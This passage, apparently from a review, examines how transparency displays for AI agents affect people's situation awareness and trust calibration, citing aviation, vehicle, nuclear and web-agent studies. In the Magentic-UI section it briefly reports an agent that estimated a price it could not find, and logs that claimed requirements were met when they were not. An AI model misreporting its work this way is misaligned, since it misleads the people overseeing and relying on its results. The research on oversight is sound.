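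The SAT levels divide the information differently from the layers of Mr. Jones's display, though the two are easy to confuse. The table compares the levels and layers for four items on the screen and two that a designer could add.

| Item | Display layer | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Camera snapshot | Raw inputs | No clear place |
| "Mishal, Jeff" in the list of people | Scene understanding | 1, as part of the agent's current state |
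| Merger meeting at 87 percent | Higher-level reasoning | 1 for the belief, 3 for its uncertainty |
| Plan behind the provenance button | Higher-level reasoning | 2 |
| "Next: open the table of companies" (not shown) | Higher-level reasoning | 1 |
| "The table will save ten minutes" (not shown) | Higher-level reasoning | 3 |

The layers sort information by how much processing produced it, which helps someone trace an error, while the SAT levels sort it by what people can learn from it about the agent. Mr. Jones's screen has three layers but very little at SAT level 3, because it doesn't show what the agent expects to happen.

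Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, so an item on a screen doesn't belong to any of them. If Jeff looked at a camera snapshot, saw Ana packing up her laptop and anticipated that the meeting would end early, he would have reached the projection level from a raw input. He could also read a prediction on the screen without understanding it.

*Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) applies the same three levels to the AI system. Its perception is the set of signals it detects and prioritises, its comprehension is how it represents the task and people's intentions, and its projection is what it anticipates. Displaying all three would let researchers compare the system's view of the situation with a person's. But the two views can agree and both be wrong, as they would be if Jeff arrived late and accepted the "tour" on the wall.

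### Frozen simulations and self-ratings

Researchers measure situation awareness in two main ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at moments the participant can't predict, hide the screen and ask questions about what was happening. They then compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate themselves afterwards on how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had available and how well they understood it.

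In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) used both measures with 24 US Army aviators. The aviators tracked a moving target, watched warning lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel tanks at the same time. Software could take over some of these tasks. In half the sessions, a panel showed its estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which the software would suggest or make a change.

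During each freeze, the software presented questions at all three of Endsley's levels. They included which warning lights were on (perception), which tasks had been automated during the previous round (comprehension), and how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload (projection). The panel significantly changed the SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection, but not any of the SART ratings.

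The measures can disagree because people don't know what they have missed. A pilot who overlooks a warning light has no reason to rate her awareness lower. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) suggests that SART may measure confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

SAGAT has weaknesses too. It covers only the facts the researchers chose to ask about. Because the screen is hidden, SAGAT also tests memory, so someone who always knows where to look for a fact can score badly. And if a question is about something only the display shows, the group with the display has an advantage.

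It is unclear whether the panel helped the aviators. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it increased workload and that comprehension and projection were better without it. Their table supports the conclusion about comprehension, with average scores of about 0.78 without the panel and 0.70 with it. But it contradicts the conclusion about projection, with average scores of about 0.29 without the panel and 0.63 with it. Multitasking and system monitoring were also better with the panel, once their reversed scoring is undone. Unless the table contains an error, the panel helped aviators anticipate events but somewhat reduced their comprehension. The evidence for hiding such panels during demanding phases of flight is therefore weak.

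### Awareness of a robot or of its surroundings

Boyce and colleagues tested the SAT model with a simulated robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. They divided 45 students into three groups. One saw the robot's current status, another also saw the terrain features that affected its choices, and the third also saw its projected status and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation.

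Chen and colleagues describe a later experiment with a similar robot in which each participant used four versions of the display. Participants understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's predictions. Adding details of its uncertainty did not help further. Comparing the same person's results across versions makes small effects easier to detect, which may explain why this experiment found a difference when Boyce and colleagues did not.

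These gains were in awareness of the robot. Participants also had to watch their surroundings for threats, which is closer to what soldiers need to be aware of. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment of this kind in which a more transparent display made little difference to how accurately people detected targets around them. "Improved situation awareness" in this literature can therefore mean that people knew more about the agent but not about their surroundings.

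A study of Mr. Jones would need separate questions about the agent and the situation. Researchers could stop a meeting at a random moment, turn off the wall display and ask Mishal what the group had just decided and which task the agent rated most likely. If the display improved only her second answer, it would have helped her understand the agent but not follow the meeting.

### Seventeen experiments and three kinds of task

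Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found 17 that met their criteria. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a decline. The results made more sense when the reviewers grouped the experiments by what people had to do.

| Person's task | Experiments | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
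|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once: better on SAGAT, unchanged on SART | Unchanged | Usually more correct decisions; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only watch the agent | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Rarely measured; no clear gain |

The pattern is plausible because a person judging a proposal can use the agent's reasons to decide, while someone who only watches may have no use for them. Colley and colleagues also found no overall gain in awareness in their vehicle experiment, in which 216 people watched a recorded drive.

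For Mr. Jones, this means the display might help most in the half of the system that was still mainly a design in 2017, where the agent proposes changes such as deleting a column from the table. People can check its reasons before they accept. While the agent only listens and updates its percentages, their role is closer to watching an agent, and they also have a conversation to follow.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of settings. More than half of the 17 experiments concerned military tasks, and 12 used people who were not experts in the work they were simulating. The smallest had 10 participants and the largest 176. Experts have since taken part in more studies. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. *Transparency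 improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists this among several studies with experts that have generally found better performance with more transparency.

### When more information does not help

The placement of information can matter as much as its content. The review describes three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In the first two, much of the added information appeared beside the equipment that the automation controlled, and operators responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and reported a lower workload. In the second, they also rated their awareness higher when spoken messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages only named the equipment.

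In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators' awareness and workload stayed the same, but they became worse at detecting when the plant deviated from normal. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators couldn't monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. Mr. Jones's wall is also a separate display, so it could distract people trying to follow a meeting.

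An extra detail can also cancel the benefit of a simple explanation. Chen and colleagues describe an agent called RoboLeader that suggested new routes for a convoy of vehicles. People chose routes better when it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. When it also said how old the report was, such as one hour, they chose about as poorly as with no reason. They may not have known whether fog reported an hour earlier would still be there. In a second experiment, where people could see information about both routes, the reasons did not clearly help.

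Even a clear display may not reveal an error that consists of something missing. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended one vehicle each time and was wrong in a quarter of the missions. In half the missions, a detailed display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

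With the detailed display, people accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they were no better at rejecting the wrong ones. When the software failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart, so people could have found the mistake by comparing the two. The experiment didn't measure situation awareness, so it's unclear whether people missed the discrepancy or noticed it and accepted the recommendation anyway.

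Professionals may have trouble using such information in real time. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers watched two types of agent direct simulated traffic. In these preliminary findings, the controllers found the techniques for revealing the agents' decisions helpful "to some extent". They cared whether they could make sense of the decisions in live operation.

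### Why the reviews disagree

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less optimistic than the review by van de Merwe and colleagues. Its statistical analysis of the combined results of ten studies did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. In a talk abstract published by TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, Rajabiyazdi adds that different versions of the transparency principle have produced contradictory results even in similar settings. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a decision-support system for maintaining machines. Showing them the rationale for its output did not measurably improve their reliance on the system or its effectiveness.

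By contrast, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) supports transparency by citing another meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). According to the 2024 paper, this meta-analysis and two narrative reviews indicate that people can use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer or feeling more burdened.

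Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers combine results. A narrative review describes which studies found an effect and looks for a pattern, while a meta-analysis estimates the average size of the effect. Suppose transparency raises scores by 10 points in three studies, has no effect in three others and lowers scores by 15 points in one. A reader who counts studies will see three gains and one loss, but the average gain is only about 2 points, which could easily be chance when results vary this much.

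Transparency may help in some situations even if studies find no average benefit. If it helps people judge proposals but distracts people who have to watch something else, an average over both will be close to zero and hide both effects. But a pattern found by sorting 17 experiments into three groups may also disappear when more results come in. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not settle this with a statistical comparison because some of the studies reported few or no statistics.

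The reviews also measure different things. Someone can become better at deciding when to accept an agent's advice without doing better at the whole task, especially if the advice is only a small part of the task. "More transparency" may mean an added reason in one study and an added prediction in another. Almost half of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used the SAT model, but earlier reviewers had found that researchers disagreed about which information belonged at each of its levels.

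Work published in 2026 has not resolved the disagreement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes the experimental evidence on transparency as "promising but incomplete". It reports that transparency tends to improve awareness and performance, but that some versions require more mental effort or have inconsistent effects across tasks.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies of situation awareness in general. People with better awareness tended to perform better, though the association was moderate. This gives designers a reason to try to improve awareness, but it doesn't show that improving it with a display would improve performance, because skilled people may be better at both. Of the seven factors linked to awareness, the type of task had the strongest association. A display that helps people approve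 an agent's proposals therefore needs to be tested separately in rooms where people mostly talk to each other.

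## Whether the display leads to the right amount of trust

When Mr. Jones proposes deleting a column from the table of companies, Mishal has to accept or reject the proposal. If the display makes her trust the agent more, she will probably accept more proposals. That helps her when the proposals are good and harms her when the agent has misunderstood what the column is for.

*Trust* is the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. This common definition comes from Lee and See, and Colley and colleagues use it in their 2022 vehicle experiment. *Reliance* is her behavior, such as accepting a proposal or taking her eyes off the road. *Reliability* is how often the agent is right in the conditions where people use it. Trust and reliance usually go together, but Mishal might accept a proposal she doubts because the meeting is running late.

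Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) applies the same standard to behaviour, calling too much reliance *misuse* and too little *disuse*.

| | The agent is right | The agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Justified reliance | Misuse |
| The person rejects | Disuse | Justified rejection |

People can also rely too much on an agent that proposes nothing. If everyone expects Mr. Jones to report an overheating projector, perhaps nobody will check it.

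More trust counts as success only if people accept more of the right proposals and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose the agent, Mr. Jones, makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right, and people accept 70 percent of them without being able to tell right from wrong. They accept 56 right proposals and 14 wrong ones. A display then raises acceptance to 90 percent for both kinds, so they accept 72 right proposals and 18 wrong ones. They now make 74 correct decisions instead of 62, but only because the agent is usually right. If accepting a wrong proposal does 10 units of damage and rejecting a right one does 1, the total damage rises from 164 to 188 units.

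### Eight versions of one drive

The 2022 experiment tested the three layers described earlier, which showed detected objects, predictions about other road users and the car's own path. Switching each layer on or off gave eight versions of the same video. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one version online, imagined riding in the car and then rated it. The table gives the main results.

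| Layer | Rating | With the layer | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Mental workload, from 1 to 20 | 12.40 | 9.89 |
| Prediction | Car recognises all pedestrians, from 1 to 7 | 4.51 | 5.65 |
| Prediction | Car recognises all vehicles, from 1 to 7 | 5.02 | 5.73 |
| Prediction | Quality of steering, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Prediction | Too many visualisations, from 1 to 7 | 4.16 | 2.53 |
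| Car's own path | Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.11 | 3.54 |

Colouring the detected objects had no significant effect on trust or workload. Hardly any version did better than the plain video.

Colley and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overtrust. Their participants had only a moderate interest in automated vehicles and probably knew little about how they work, yet they rated the car highly when they saw none of its processing. The networks that coloured the objects and predicted pedestrians' intentions made mistakes, and the colours flickered. People who saw these faults may have lowered their opinion of the car for good reason.

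The experiment can't establish whether the display leads to the right amount of trust, because there was no automated car whose reliability could be compared with the ratings. The researchers filmed the drive with a phone from the passenger seat, and no participant rode in a vehicle. The fall in trust is especially hard to explain as a response to the car's real weaknesses, because it came from the hand-drawn arrows for the car's path, and these contained no information about how well any planner worked.

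Some ratings also fell for things the layer didn't show. People who saw predictions thought the car steered worse, although the drive was the same in every version. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality spreads to others. Visual clutter might have had a similar effect. Either way, a display can lower people's trust without making that trust more accurate.

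### Why other vehicle displays raised trust

In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in a virtual-reality car. On each ride, a child, a blind person and a dog unexpectedly crossed the road. All four displays tested raised trust. People also became more willing to leave the car in control and rated its developers as better intentioned. The car detected every hazard with or without a display, so the added trust was deserved in this simulation, but a display might have raised trust just as much in a less reliable car.

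In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) coloured the objects a car had detected. They first used a simulated city, where the colouring was perfect, and then video of a real city, where a real network detected the objects. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) drew the predicted paths of other vehicles and the car's own planned path, with blue for certain and red for uncertain. In their video of a real town, a person drove the car, but a working planner calculated its planned path.

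The table compares trust with and without a display. The figures from the 2022 and 2023 experiments can be compared with each other, because participants answered the same two questions about trust, but not with the figures from the 2021 experiments, which used a different questionnaire.

| Experiment | People | Source of the display | Trust without | Trust with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, 2021 | 20 | Perfect simulation | 3.80 | 5.41 to 5.69 |
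| Simulated city, 2021 | 32 | Perfect simulation | 4.29 | 5.17 with the fullest windshield display |
| Real city, 2021 | 41 | Real detection network | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Real city, 2022, car's path | 216 | Arrows drawn by hand | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Real town, 2023, car's path | 238 | Real planner | 3.41 | 3.71 |

The results probably disagree partly because only some participants could compare rides with and without a display. In the two simulations from 2021, each person experienced both, so a ride without a display may have seemed to lack something. In another part of the 2023 study, 280 people each watched a single version of a simulated drive, and none of the displays had a significant effect on trust.

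Visible errors in the display also matter. The real network's colours flickered in the 2021 city video, and average trust stayed the same even though people rated the car's ability to recognise objects more highly. Trust may have risen for some people and fallen for others. One participant wrote that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had overtrusted the car without it.

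The results for showing the car's own path are the hardest to reconcile, because it lowered trust in 2022 and raised it in 2023. People who didn't see the path trusted the car about equally in both experiments. The 2023 video showed a calm town instead of a busy city centre and used a single line instead of arrows. The 2023 instructions also explained what the colours meant, which the instructions quoted in the 2022 paper don't. Any of these differences, or the working planner, could explain the opposite results.

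None of this shows which group trusted the car the right amount. In their 2023 paper, Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration would require measuring the car's capability and comparing cars at different levels.

### Trust over repeated rides

Most of these experiments measured trust after a few minutes. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched an eight-minute drive every morning and evening for three days. The display coloured detected objects and marked whether pedestrians intended to cross. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third.

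Everyone saw the display, so the study can't separate its effect from that of watching six uneventful rides. All participants also saw the videos in the same order, so the later ones may just have been easier to watch. Average trust rose over the three days, although the detection software didn't improve. Of the 25 people who left comments, ten complained about mistakes, such as a statue marked as a person or people missed at a bus stop, and their comments suggest that these errors reduced their trust. The rise in average trust could mean that people had started with too little trust, or that they were getting used to the errors.

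A display can improve people's behaviour without increasing their trust. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier driving experiment, by Helldin and others, in which bars showed how well the automation could cope. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the car less but took over control faster, so a trust questionnaire alone would have made the display look like a failure.

Studies have also taken place in real vehicles, and in their 2026 paper on adjustable displays, Colley and colleagues cite some in which displays improved usefulness and user experience. These results are good reasons to install a display, but they don't show that passengers can tell when to intervene.

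### Accepting and rejecting an agent's results

When people check an agent's finished result, researchers can mark their decision as right or wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used this approach in February 2026 with Magentic-UI, the web agent whose log was wrong about the contents of a shopping cart. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the opening study, people gave the agent tasks and could watch or redirect it. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three then got the right answer.

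The researchers next made three kinds of summary by hand for finished runs. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main steps in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would not bring guests. Participants judged whether each result was correct, and they could always open the full log.

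| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each checked four results with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the results were wrong. After each judgement, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The paper reports percentages and averages, which can be used to calculate the number of answers in each row.

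| Agent's result | Participant's judgement | Original interface | Average confidence | New interface | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right | Rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Wrong | Accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The new interface led to two more correct judgements overall, but only because nobody using it rejected a right result.

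### What the effect sizes mean

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages relative to how much individual answers vary:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the original) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the answers, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. For confidence in wrong results that people accepted, the gap is 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 and s is about 1.34. Dividing the gap by s gives 0.88, and multiplying by J lowers this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 would put the average answer with the new interface above about 80 percent of those with the original.

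Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent, an effect size of 0.18 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94). The result is compatible with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

When people correctly identified a wrong result, they took 230 seconds instead of 271, an effect of −0.65. The interval for this effect includes zero, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. Across all answers, people saved only about 12 seconds.

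The interval for the 0.85 estimate runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the increase in confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The estimate is also based on 11 answers per interface, and some people gave more than one answer.

People should be more confident when they accept a right result than when they accept a wrong one. With the original interface, their confidence was 1.41 points higher for right results, but with the new one it was 0.11 points lower. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a serious drawback, because the new interface would have removed the doubt that can prompt people to check a wrong result before acting on it.

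### Does a sensible process make a wrong result convincing?

Six of the 12 people who used the handmade summaries accepted a wrong result and explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Some of HANSEL's users similarly checked only that an agent had taken the expected actions.

A sensible process is often weak evidence that the result is right. A good plan for the aquarium task is to open the aquarium's website, find the prices, add up the price of four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. The flowchart would look much the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely whether the result is right or wrong should not change a person's confidence in the result. If it makes her more confident, she is trusting the agent too much.

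The low score for flowcharts fits this explanation, but the comparison is weak. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart tasks may have been harder. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is also only six answers out of 23. And people's stated reasons may not be what persuaded them, since someone who has already accepted a result can easily find its process reasonable.

Seeing the agent's steps can also help people notice errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. Others became suspicious when the agent did something they would not have done. Hiding the steps would remove these clues, and people who used the specification found it hard to follow without the steps. They went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart.

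A direct test would give people the same wrong results with and without an account of the process. Some accounts should contain a visible mistake and others should look sensible throughout. If the sensible-looking accounts made people accept more wrong results than no account did, the explanation would have much better support.

### Requirements and assumptions

One response is for the display to list the requirements an answer must meet and the assumptions behind it. For the aquarium task, this specification could list "current child's price found" as a requirement and "the family does not live in Washington State" as an assumption. A person can then look for the missing price without reading every step, or notice that the family does live there. Participants liked the specification best on average, and it had the highest score for catching wrong results.

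That advantage did not appear in the final study, where people missed as many wrong results with the new interface as with the original. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. People might rely on the requirements more in everyday use, when they have less time.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have caused the false confidence, but they didn't test a version without them. They marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log listed it as met, even if the log was wrong. A green mark therefore showed only what the agent had claimed, though it looked as if someone had checked the work. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the marks.

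A safer design would distinguish "the agent reports that it found the price" from "a separate check found this price on the page". It could also leave the requirement unmarked until the user has opened the source. This would take longer, so it makes most sense for results where a mistake would be serious. The list of assumptions needs similar care, because a short list can look complete when it isn't. Two participants worried about this when they saw few assumptions or none.

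### How to test calibration

The simplest good experiment would compare a reliable agent with a faulty one, each with and without the display. Suppose people without the display rate their trust in both agents at 3.5 out of 5 because they can't tell them apart. With the display, they rate the reliable agent 4.0 and the faulty one 2.5. Average trust has fallen from 3.5 to 3.25, but the display has worked. The experiment should also count how often people accept right and wrong proposals, because ratings alone don't show what people would do.

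The faults have to be known in advance and should affect different parts of the agent. If a microphone in Mr. Jones's room fails, Mishal should trust the agent's guess about the topic less but still trust its list of people present. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) similarly notes that after a car makes a driving error, a pleasant conversation with it could restore a passenger's acceptance before its driving has improved. The paper recommends looking at what people later delegate and monitor, and how they respond to the car's limitations, instead of relying on favourable ratings.

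Such a test must also last long enough for trust to fall and recover. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) summarises research in which an obvious error caused a sharp drop in trust that later corrections partly repaired. That drop can be too large, as when someone stops using an agent after one mistake in a hundred. Researchers should therefore repair the microphone halfway through the study and check whether Mishal starts accepting good proposals again. A group without the display would show how much she could have learned from the agent's mistakes alone.

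Some of the planted faults should be ones the agent doesn't detect. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), pedestrians trusted an automated vehicle more when it showed a high confidence level. Displaying confidence helps only if the number is reliable. During the job interview, Mr. Jones would show 98 percent for a merger meeting, and a person who trusted that number would accept the wrong table. To pass this part of the test, she would have to notice from the transcript or the camera pictures that the number was wrong.
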